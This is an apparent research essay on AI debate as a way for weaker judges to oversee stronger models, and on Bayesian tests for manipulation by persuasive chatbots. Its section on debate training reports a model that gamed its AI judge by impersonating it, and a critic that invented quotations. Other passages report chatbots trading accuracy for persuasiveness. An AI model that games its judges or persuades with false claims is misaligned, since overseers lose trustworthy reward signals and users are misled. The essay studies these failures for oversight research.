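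Polarisation is harder to defend. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006), participants read arguments on both sides of political issues, and their attitudes became more extreme, especially if they had started with strong opinions. Two people who assign the same likelihood ratios to the same arguments can't move in opposite directions after reading them. Participants who moved apart must therefore have weighed the arguments differently, perhaps because each checked only the unwelcome ones.

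In Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment, the inconsistent arguments for the left-wing and right-wing conclusions on each topic used essentially the same sentences in a different order. Participants still preferred the version that matched their own politics. Better evidence in one version can't explain this preference. A Bayesian could reply that the two groups believed different sentences. Someone who doubts official crime figures, for example, has reason to give them less weight, and such doubts are often correlated with political outlook.

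This reply may well be true, but a similar one could be made to almost any result. Tappin and Gadsby concede that a Bayesian model can fit nearly any pattern of data if researchers can choose the priors and likelihoods freely. They conclude that much of the evidence neither supports nor undermines the idea that people reason as Bayesians. Researchers who see bias have a similar problem, because they need to know how an unbiased person would have answered. Hahn and Harris (2014) describe standard questionnaires on which perfectly rational people would appear too optimistic about their own risk of illness, partly because a coarse rating scale distorts their answers.

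Researchers can test the theory by asking people for their likelihoods before they know which side the evidence favours. For example, believers and sceptics could say how often a given kind of study would get a positive result if a claim were true and if it were false. If they give the same figures, they should shift by the same log odds when they learn the result. Sceptics who accept a likelihood ratio of 3 in advance and then update by much less have either counted their prior twice or found a new reason for doubt, and the researcher can ask them which. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) likewise describes an experimental design for separating politically motivated reasoning from truth-seeking Bayesian updating.

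### Measuring how far a debate moves its judges

A rating of quality is a poor way to score an AI debater because it mixes the evidence with what the rater already believed. AI judges have this problem too. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found that language models scored a bare assertion that matched their training higher than a well-made argument against it, even when told to judge only the rhetoric.

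A better method would be to ask judges for a probability before and after the debate and score the change in log odds. The believer who went from 90% to 96% and the sceptic who went from 10% to 25% would then count as about equally persuaded. In percentage points, the sceptic would seem to have moved more than twice as far. Some debate trials have grouped judges by prior belief, which lets researchers check whether people who start on opposite sides respond differently to the same debate.

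Asking judges for a probability in advance might make them reluctant to change it. In experiments on political arguments, the order of the questions didn't affect ratings, which is mildly reassuring, but the experiments didn't measure changes of belief. Researchers could check by asking only some of the judges beforehand and comparing the two groups' final answers.

Log odds also magnify small differences near certainty. Going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. A judge who answers 100% has infinite log odds, so researchers would need to cap the answers, perhaps at 1% and 99%. People also answer somewhat inconsistently, so a judge who carelessly says 95% at first will probably say something less extreme the second time, whatever the debaters argue. A comparison group that answers twice without reading a debate would show how much of the shift comes from this inconsistency.

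The shift is also a bad basis for paying judges. If pay depended on how far judges moved towards the truth, a judge who was 70% sure of an answer could expect to earn more by claiming to be 99.9% sure. Judges could also gain by pretending to start out further from the answer they favoured. Paying them according to the logarithm of the final probability they gave to the correct answer avoids both problems.

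A larger limitation is that the shift measures an argument's persuasiveness, not its strength. A judge who believes an invented neutron count will move as far as one who believes a genuine count. To find out whether a judge moved by the right amount, researchers need an independent estimate of the likelihood ratio, such as one from experts who have checked the sources. They also need to ask the judge for a probability after each turn, because a judge whose probability ends where it began may have ignored the debate or given full weight to two strong arguments that cancelled out.

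## Do AI debates lead judges to the truth?

Estimating likelihood ratios takes a lot of work, and researchers can arguably evaluate debate without it. The purpose of a debate is to reach true verdicts, so they can choose questions whose answers they know, hide those answers from the judges, and count how many verdicts are right. If debate produces more correct verdicts than other procedures, people have a good reason to use it, even if nobody can explain what made the winning arguments good. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked.

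A judge might learn which arguments to trust by being told only which answers were right. For the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan trained an AI judge to answer questions correctly from the debaters' arguments while the debaters learned to win. This did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters against copies of themselves did.

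*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a simpler case, in which an agent that could see a whole image named what it showed and revealed four of its 36 squares as support. The judge, a small image classifier that was given no theory of argument, saw only the claim and those four squares. After training on the right answers, the judge mostly believed the agent but gave low scores to claims that the squares showed were false. This led the agent to name handwritten digits correctly about 94% of the time.

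### Debates about a hidden text

In the first successful trials, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that the stories he and his colleagues used in 2023 were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, and that debaters could show the judge certified quotations from them. Judges were right more often after debates than after consultancies. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

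In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with language models as debaters. They also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. Recchia and colleagues point out that judges therefore became less accurate as consultants improved, since the consultants were wrong half the time.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate was less reliable and didn't consistently beat letting the judges answer without help. Part of the earlier success may therefore have come from the quotations, because a judge can accept a certified quotation as strong evidence without trusting the debater,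 but has no such certificate for a mathematical argument.

### Judges who start out wrong

Judges in the hidden-text trials had no opinion about the stories, but for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges with opinions about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. The judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. In each of 448 debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In another 448 sessions, the judge questioned a single consultant.

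Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics, but consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by about 7 points and raised sceptics' by 5. Rahman and colleagues are therefore a little misleading when they report that debate helped mainstream judges most. They base this on the gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy, which was 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but the two groups differ here because of the effect of consultancy.

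The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy (64% and 62% in the debates), so a person's general outlook was only weakly related to whether they were right about a particular claim. The trial is therefore a weaker test of debate against firmly held false beliefs than it seems. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI models as judges.

Carro and colleagues studied 100 debates on ten technologies, including the one about the fusion reactor, and found a much larger difference between people with true and false general beliefs. Among people with a false general belief, such as that nobody had achieved controlled fusion, the share who picked the right statement rose from 20% before the debate to 44% afterwards. Among people whose general belief was true, it rose from 62% to 70%.

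Overall, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in consultancy. The trial involved 507 people, but the debate figures come from 92 of them and the consultancy figures from 80. Of those 92, 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The rise in debate is statistically significant, but the 9-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance.

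The debate group also started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. If some judges were guessing and guessed again, accuracy would have risen towards 50% without any help from the debaters. The table separates judges who started out right from those who started out wrong, which helps show whether guessing explains the result. It covers both trials, with figures calculated from the published results.

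| Questions and procedure | Wrong at first, then switched to the right answer | Right at first, then switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Technology, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Technology, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

If judges were only guessing again, they would switch answers equally often whether their first answer was right or wrong. That is roughly what happened in the technology consultancies. After debates, however, judges who were wrong at first switched about three times as often as those who were right, so something in the debates led them towards the truth.

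The table also shows that debate was no better than consultancy at correcting wrong judges. Its advantage was that far fewer judges who started out right abandoned their answers. When a COVID-19 consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if the consultant was wrong. An opponent seems to help mainly by giving judges who are already right a reason to keep their answers.

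Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the 89 people's accuracy was not significantly better than guessing, and the true difference between the two groups could be more than 10 percentage points in either direction.

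### How confident judges become

An overseer also needs to know how far to trust a verdict. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the judge was right and 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debate, scoring 0.231, but worse after consultancy, scoring 0.335.

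In Carro and colleagues' trial, consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 0–100 scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in debate.

Judges' confidence after a debate still helped separate right verdicts from wrong ones. In a larger sample of people who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75% of those whose confidence was at least 85. An overseer could accept these high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to experts, but only about 28% of verdicts met that threshold, and a quarter of those were wrong.

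### AI models as judges

If debate is used to provide training feedback, AI models will probably have to do most of the judging. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to several models, and the table gives the results for those not told to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
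| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall was not significant, but its similar fall after consultancy (84.4% to 76.6%) was.

Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the dishonest debater had more chances to mislead them than the honest one had to correct them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would explain why people gained more than most of the models and why the hidden-text trials succeeded. It doesn't explain why Gemma, which could answer fewer questions than the others beforehand, lost the most accuracy. Judges may also need to be capable enough to follow the arguments.

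In other runs, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debate when it had the false belief, and rose from 91% to 93% when it had the true one. In people, this would look like polarisation. But they had told the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough, so it may only have been role-playing. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%.

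### Groups of judges

Judges who make different mistakes can correct one another, so Carro and colleagues also tried several ways of combining verdicts. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The groups' majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted in proportion to each voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

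These are the highest final accuracies in the human experiments. The groups voted both before and after the debate, so the 19-point rise measures the effect of the debate, not of voting. Individuals who had read debates were right about 61% of the time, so majority voting added a point or two. Weighting votes by confidence changed the result in a net two of the 72 groups. Three people who were each right 61% of the time and made independent mistakes would reach about 66% by majority vote, so even in theory, voting in small groups can't add much to the accuracy of judges at this level.

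Discussion didn't help people either. In a separate experiment, 127 people read a debate and then talked it over in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and gave two of them one general belief and the third the opposite belief. Copies outvoted after the debate changed their answers during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for copies in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the outvoted copies switched to the majority's answer 54% of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

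When outvoted, copies with the true general belief abandoned the right answer more often (26%) than copies with the false belief adopted it (18%). Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They also give a less worrying explanation, which is that the instructions made copies with the false belief hold it more firmly. All of these judges were AI models. In the human discussions, about as many people moved towards the truth as away from it.

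The pattern reversed when the panel consisted of different models with different invented backgrounds. On diverse panels of seven, outvoted judges gave up right answers 11% of the time and wrong ones 28% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. A judge has reason to give more weight to disagreement from a different model, since copies of one model share their mistakes. But Carro and colleagues changed the models and the backgrounds together, so we can't tell which change helped.

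### A critic that knows more than the judge

Beating consultancy is a fairly easy test, because a consultant that has to defend a wrong answer half the time is an unusually bad source of advice, and nobody would choose to set one up that way. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) also argues that the usual debate experiments don't generalise to other ways of supervising AI systems.

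*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, uses a fairer comparison. A model called the proposer answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, then defends its answer. In debate, a critic also reads the answer, decides whether it agrees, and explains why. The judge, a weaker model, labels the answer right or wrong. A company could use these labels as training rewards.

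The table shows how much the critic improved the labels, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to labelling right and wrong answers. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
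| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones in the first three pairs but not in the last two, where the judge also did less checking once it had a critic. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough. The experiment can't show whether the critic's advantage over the judge or the judge's own checking matters more, because there were only five pairs and the two conditions always held or failed together. The gain for the larger Qwen pair halved, to 7.3, when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

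The critic's main benefit was that judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Accepting wrong answers is the more important kind of error in training, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and letting both sides reply to each other changed almost nothing.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes one case in which debate worked and one in which it didn't. In the first, a program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) with n points in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total s. The program's test for whether the total was possible was too weak. Without a critic, the judge went through the supplied examples and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out that the total can never be less than 2n − 1, the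 judge worked this out for itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

In the second case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was 0. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for n = 0. The program had no such rule, and the judge would have seen this if it had looked at the code.

Both critics made strong objections, but only the first judge tested the objection and used the result as evidence. The second judge treated it as a claim that conflicted with the other speaker's.

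### Training models with debate

These trials used models that had never been trained against the judges they had to convince. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests the effect of such training. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task well. One model, called Alice, solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker AI judge decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, a second copy of the model, called Bob, criticised the solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

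Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks that impersonated it or declared the problem flawed. She impersonated the judge in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy reached a plateau and peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without Bob.

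The plateau matters more than the extra 2 points, because a company training a model on tasks without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. The study is good evidence that an opponent can slow reward hacking, at least in mathematics.

The paper is much less encouraging about the quality of the arguments. In early runs, Bob won almost every debate because the judge favoured his very long criticisms, and the researchers had to limit him to 150 words. Even then he used bold type and capitals and quibbled about the wording of problems. In some runs his instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded for defeating Alice, and by late in training he rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him.

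In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team accept much of this as part of the method. They keep only Alice's first answer and discard the debate, so on their outcome-only view, the training succeeds if Alice's answers improve, even if Bob lies. But they worry that the word limit, which keeps Bob from fooling the judge, also keeps him from explaining subtle errors.

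In a side experiment, the researchers trained Bob on the true answers in two ways. He learned to say accurately whether Alice was right, but when his job was to convince the judge of the true verdict, he improved only slowly. This judge was very hard to persuade of the truth, even for a debater that could recognize it.

Gould and colleagues (2026) had mixed results in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*. They imitated training by generating many answers and keeping the ones that did best with the judge. Extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but improving the critic as well as the proposer added almost nothing.

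### What a verdict leaves out

Even if debate raises accuracy, the arguments still matter. People want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody knows, so researchers have to assume that the accuracy they measured on questions with known answers will carry over. Whether it does depends on why the judges were right.

One possible reason is that today's models argue less forcefully for false claims. Carro and colleagues had to require each debater to argue consistently for one position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same one. The number of correct verdicts doesn't show whether judges reasoned well or the false side argued weakly. If weak arguments were partly responsible, judges would be less accurate when a debater had been trained to argue for falsehoods.

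A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. The DeepMind judge decided only whether Alice's final answer was correct, so she could earn full marks for a flawed solution. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models reached correct answers through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months. A critic who exposes such a step makes a strong objection to the reasoning, but a judge who rejects the answer because of it reaches the wrong verdict.

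Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the judge could have learned from the transcript. In the earlier example of twenty studies, an ideal judge would be right about 58% of the time when each debater could show five studies, and 94% of the time when each could show ten. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' debates were right 57.6% of the time, but nobody knows which case those debates resemble. If they contained as little evidence as the five-study case, the judges did about as well as anyone could, and researchers would need to improve the debates. If they contained as much as the ten-study case, the judges missed most of the evidence, and researchers would need to improve the judges.

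None of the trials with people estimated how much a transcript should have changed its judges' beliefs. Even their measurements of how much those beliefs did change are hard to use, because judges reported their confidence rather than a probability. Someone choosing between two statements should never give the chosen one a probability below 50%. Yet one of Carro and colleagues' groups reported an average confidence of 48.5 before the debate, on a scale where 0 meant "not at all confident". These people probably used 0, not 50, to mean they were guessing, so their answers can't be used directly in Bayes' theorem.

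### A trial with a Bayesian benchmark

A trial could fill this gap if the researchers created the evidence themselves. Suppose one of two fictional factories, Northfield or Southwick, made a batch of faulty valves, and a computer chooses which one at random, with equal probability. The computer then generates laboratory test results. Strong tests point to the right factory 80% of the time and weak tests two-thirds of the time. The judges learn these figures in advance. A strong test has a likelihood ratio of 4, or 2 units on the base-2 log-odds scale, and a weak test has a ratio of 2, or 1 unit.

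In the first version of the trial, the judge and both debaters see the same test results, and one debater argues for each factory. The debaters don't know how the coin landed, so their speeches can't add evidence beyond the test results and can only help or hinder the judge in weighing them. The judge gives a probability for Northfield before the debate, after each turn and at the end.

Suppose two strong tests point to Northfield and three weak ones to Southwick. The evidence favours Northfield by 4 − 3 = 1 unit, so a judge should raise their probability for Northfield from 50% to 67%. The table shows three judges who reach different probabilities.

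| Final probability for Northfield | Actual shift | Error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | +1 | 0 | Northfield |
| 89% | +3 | +2 | Northfield |
| 33% | −1 | −2 | Southwick |

The third judge may have counted the tests without noticing that some were stronger than others. In one out of three such cases, Southwick did make the valves. In those cases, a trial that counted only right verdicts would mark the third judge right and the first judge wrong. Over many cases, the first judge would score higher than the third, but the second judge would score the same as the first despite being far too confident.

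Other judges would see the same test results with no debate, or with arguments from a single consultant. If judges who saw only the test results made smaller errors than those who also read a debate, the debate would be making judges less accurate.

Researchers could also keep the speeches word for word and change how accurate the tests are. If strong tests were right only 60% of the time, each would have a ratio of 1.5, and the same results should leave the judge at 22% for Northfield instead of 67%. If the speeches didn't mention the old figure, a judge following the evidence would change sides, and one who stayed at 67% would be responding to the speeches.

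The second version would let the debaters choose the evidence. Both would see twenty test results, but each could show the judge only five. The judge would then have to account for how the debaters chose their results, which makes the right answer harder to calculate. But because the debaters are programs, researchers could run them without a judge on 20,000 simulated cases, half with each factory at fault. If the debaters showed a particular combination of results in 600 of the Northfield cases and 200 of the Southwick cases, that combination would have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of Northfield, regardless of how strong the individual results looked.

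The image experiment came fairly close to this. When the judge had learned only from randomly chosen squares, stronger consultants exploited it, and the share of images named correctly fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the set of images. Debate prevented most of this loss. But when the judge had trained on squares that the agents chose, debate was no better than consultancy in nearly every comparison. At least in that setting, having an opponent helped mainly by making up for the judge's failure to allow for how the agents selected the evidence. The second version of the valve trial could show whether the same is true of people.

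If judges' errors in the trial had a standard deviation of 2 units, 400 independent judgements would be enough to estimate the average error to within about 0.2 units. Researchers could then train the debaters to win and repeat the trial at intervals. If the tests stayed equally strong but judges moved further each time towards whichever debater had trained longer, that would be a sign of judge hacking. It could appear before the number of wrong verdicts rose, because a judge can become badly overconfident while still picking the right side.

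The obvious weakness is that disputes about valves with published error rates are much tidier than disputes about fusion. A more realistic trial could hide the tests in longer documents about an invented subject. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes a debate experiment that used page-length fictional material and let the experimenter set how much more the debaters knew than the judge. For real subjects, experts would have to estimate the likelihood ratios, and they would often disagree, so the benchmark would be a range, such as the 3.5 to 18 for the newspaper report of the fusion record. If two judges started at one in three and both picked the right answer, one who finished at 75% would be within that range, while one who finished at 99% would have moved much too far.

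## Can a Bayesian standard detect manipulation?

A judge who ends up 99% confident in a claim when the evidence supports 75% may have misread the evidence, or a speaker may have manipulated them. Manipulation matters most outside debates, because people who talk to a chatbot usually don't hear from an opponent. A test for manipulation has to distinguish it from good argument, which also changes people's minds.

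### Three definitions of manipulation

Many philosophers think that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna borrows a definition of its opposite, rational persuasion, from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. A speaker rationally persuades a listener by giving reasons for a belief and doing nothing else to bring it about. The listener must adopt the belief because of some of those reasons, and the speaker must intend all of this. Flattery and frightening music fail this test because they don't work by giving reasons.

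Another definition is based on the speaker's intent to mislead, which is awkward for AI because many people doubt that AI systems have intentions. McKenna suggests using the intentions of whoever deploys the system instead. This works well if a company builds a chatbot to sell bad investments, but less well if nobody wanted the chatbot to mislead anyone. The system may also be unable to recognize when its arguments are bad. De Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, found that language models could sway both participants and audiences in informal debates, but couldn't show that they understood how good an argument was or whether a claim had supporting premises.

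A Bayesian can ask instead whether the speaker moved the listener's belief further than the evidence warrants:

excess shift = log₂(odds after / odds before) − log₂(likelihood ratio)

Both terms count movement towards the speaker's side as positive. Suppose someone goes from 50% to 90% after hearing an argument with a likelihood ratio of 2. Their odds rise from 1 to 9, a shift of 3.17 units in base-2 logarithms, but the argument warranted a shift of only 1 unit, to 67%. The excess is about 2.2 units (1.5 with natural logarithms), which means they treated the argument as 4.5 times as strong as it was.

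This measure doesn't require knowing the speaker's intentions. But an excess is only a possible sign of manipulation, because people also overreact to honest speakers.

### Hard cases for the excess shift

The three definitions often disagree.

| Case | Bypasses reason? | Intent to mislead? | Excess shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advocate shows only the true studies that favour her side | No | Yes | Only if the ratio allows for her selection |
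| A patient takes a good doctor's word | Yes, read strictly | No | Not if the ratio includes the doctor's reliability |
| A friend honestly repeats an invented statistic | No | No | Yes, if whoever sets the ratio knows it is invented |
| A frightening film gets a smoker to accept a well-established risk | Yes | No | No |
| A salesperson wears down a customer who still thinks the product is bad | Yes | No | No |

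The advocate is the most important case for AI. In the earlier example, she picked five favourable studies out of twenty and moved a naive judge from 50% to 97%. If we calculate the ratio by taking each study at face value, the excess is zero. If we account for how she chose the studies, it is about 4.8 units. The measure can detect misleading selection, but only if the person using it knows what the speaker left out.

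Even that isn't always enough to detect manipulation. The prosecutor who designed an investigation to win convictions raised the judge's probability of guilt from 30% to 50%, but the result warranted exactly that shift. The excess is therefore zero, even though the prosecutor clearly steered the verdict.

The patient's case shows that the ratio has to include the speaker's reliability. If a doctor's bare recommendation moves the patient from 50% to 90%, the excess is 3.17 units if we count only the stated reasons, but zero if the doctor's word has a ratio of 9. Now suppose the doctor is an actor in a convincing office. The patient has reasoned just as well, so the excess is still zero given what the patient could know, but it is 3.17 units given what an investigator knows. A manipulation detector needs the investigator's version because it tests the influence rather than the listener's reasoning.

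Lowering someone's trust can mislead them too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was instructed not to fabricate evidence and tried to persuade people to accept the consensus among economists. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. If its evidence was sound and people could check it, a warning about bias would have moved them further from what the evidence supported.

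The smoker's case is difficult because people often react too weakly to evidence. Suppose the evidence warrants a shift of 4 units, but a smoker who read it in plain words would shift by only 2. The film adds the other 2, so the excess is zero even though fear caused half the shift. Researchers could detect the film's added effect by randomly giving some people the plain version. But a difference between the groups wouldn't prove manipulation, because a clear explanation would also shift people more than a dull one. The film becomes a problem when the same fear accompanies an argument that warrants no shift, because it then shifts the viewer 2 units more than the argument warrants.

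Listeners who underreact to evidence can also make an honest speaker look manipulative. If a lawyer argues honestly for the weaker side, the evidence may warrant a shift of 4 units against her. If a cautious listener moves only 2 units against her, she has an excess of 2 units in her favor.

The salesperson changes what the customer does without changing what the customer believes, so a measure of belief can't detect this influence. We would have to compare the choice with the customer's beliefs and goals. Suppose the product costs $200, and the customer thinks there is a 20% chance that it is worth $500 to them and an 80% chance that it is worthless. Buying it means an expected loss of $100, so if they buy it anyway, something other than their beliefs about the product explains the purchase.

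### Chatbots that persuade with facts

In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, chatbots mostly gave reasons, as rational persuasion requires. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

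The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less persuasive than that basic instruction. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Personalising the messages added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

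*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in elections. In the US, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that these conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effects were about three times as large in Canada and Poland. Science in Poland reported that when the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

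In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) considers this good news for human rationality, because the models had to persuade people with evidence and argument. He expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable. His view is reassuring about manipulation that bypasses reason, but a listener can reason well from false or one-sided information. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and a January 2026 study by Thomas Costello and others in which language models convinced people to believe such theories.

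Many of the chatbots' factual claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker to rate 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The table shows how some changes to the models affected persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
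| Choosing each reply for its predicted persuasiveness (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on conversations that had persuaded people (open models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a model to use fabricated information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

In the first row, a second model predicted how persuasive each of at least 12 possible replies would be, and the chatbot sent the top-rated one. The chatbot's accuracy fell, even though nobody told it to lie. Stafford compares this to the philosophical notion of bullshit, speech meant to sound right without regard to whether it is true. A definition that requires an intent to mislead would not cover this behavior.

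Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* says AIs are equally persuasive when lying and telling the truth. The last row of the table is weak evidence for this, since telling the model to fabricate made only 2.5% more of its claims inaccurate. But Hackenburg and colleagues also compared all their conditions and found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded people more, after controlling for the total number of claims.

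They estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate. If each of these added the usual 0.3 points, inaccurate claims would account for only about 2 of the 15.9 points. This very rough calculation suggests that a perfect fact-checker would leave most of the chatbot's influence in place.

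Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In the US, the gap between the pro-Trump and pro-Harris chatbots was 22.5 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. To check whether the AI fact-checker was politically biased, the researchers showed 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the combined group agreed with all 80.

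Accuracy doesn't show whether an argument is manipulative either. David Rand, who worked on both studies, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Neither study measured what the chatbots left out.

### A test that needs no likelihood ratios

We can't calculate an excess shift from these experiments, because nobody estimated how strong the arguments were and agreement with a policy isn't a probability. Bayes' theorem still gives a rough test for whole groups.

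A person who reasons correctly can't expect evidence to raise their probability on average, because if they expected that, they should raise it before seeing the evidence. The judge in the prosecutor example finishes at 50% in 60 cases and 0% in 40, an average of 30%, the same as at the start. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses this theory to build a benchmark for AI persuasion and calls this condition Bayes plausibility.

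Suppose researchers choose a chatbot's side at random, and its listeners know this and have accurate expectations about what it could say for either side. Over many questions, their average probability shouldn't move towards whichever side the chatbot defends. But in Lin and colleagues' US experiment, support moved 2 to 3 points towards whichever candidate the chatbot favoured. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which suggests that they made too little allowance for one-sided arguments, though the shift was small.

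The shift may also have innocent explanations. Participants may not have known that the researchers had chosen the side at random. Many may also have underestimated the case for the other party, so that the chatbot corrected a mistake. The test can show that a group moved too far on average, given what it should have expected, but not which conversations caused this.

### Looking for fallacies and pressure tactics

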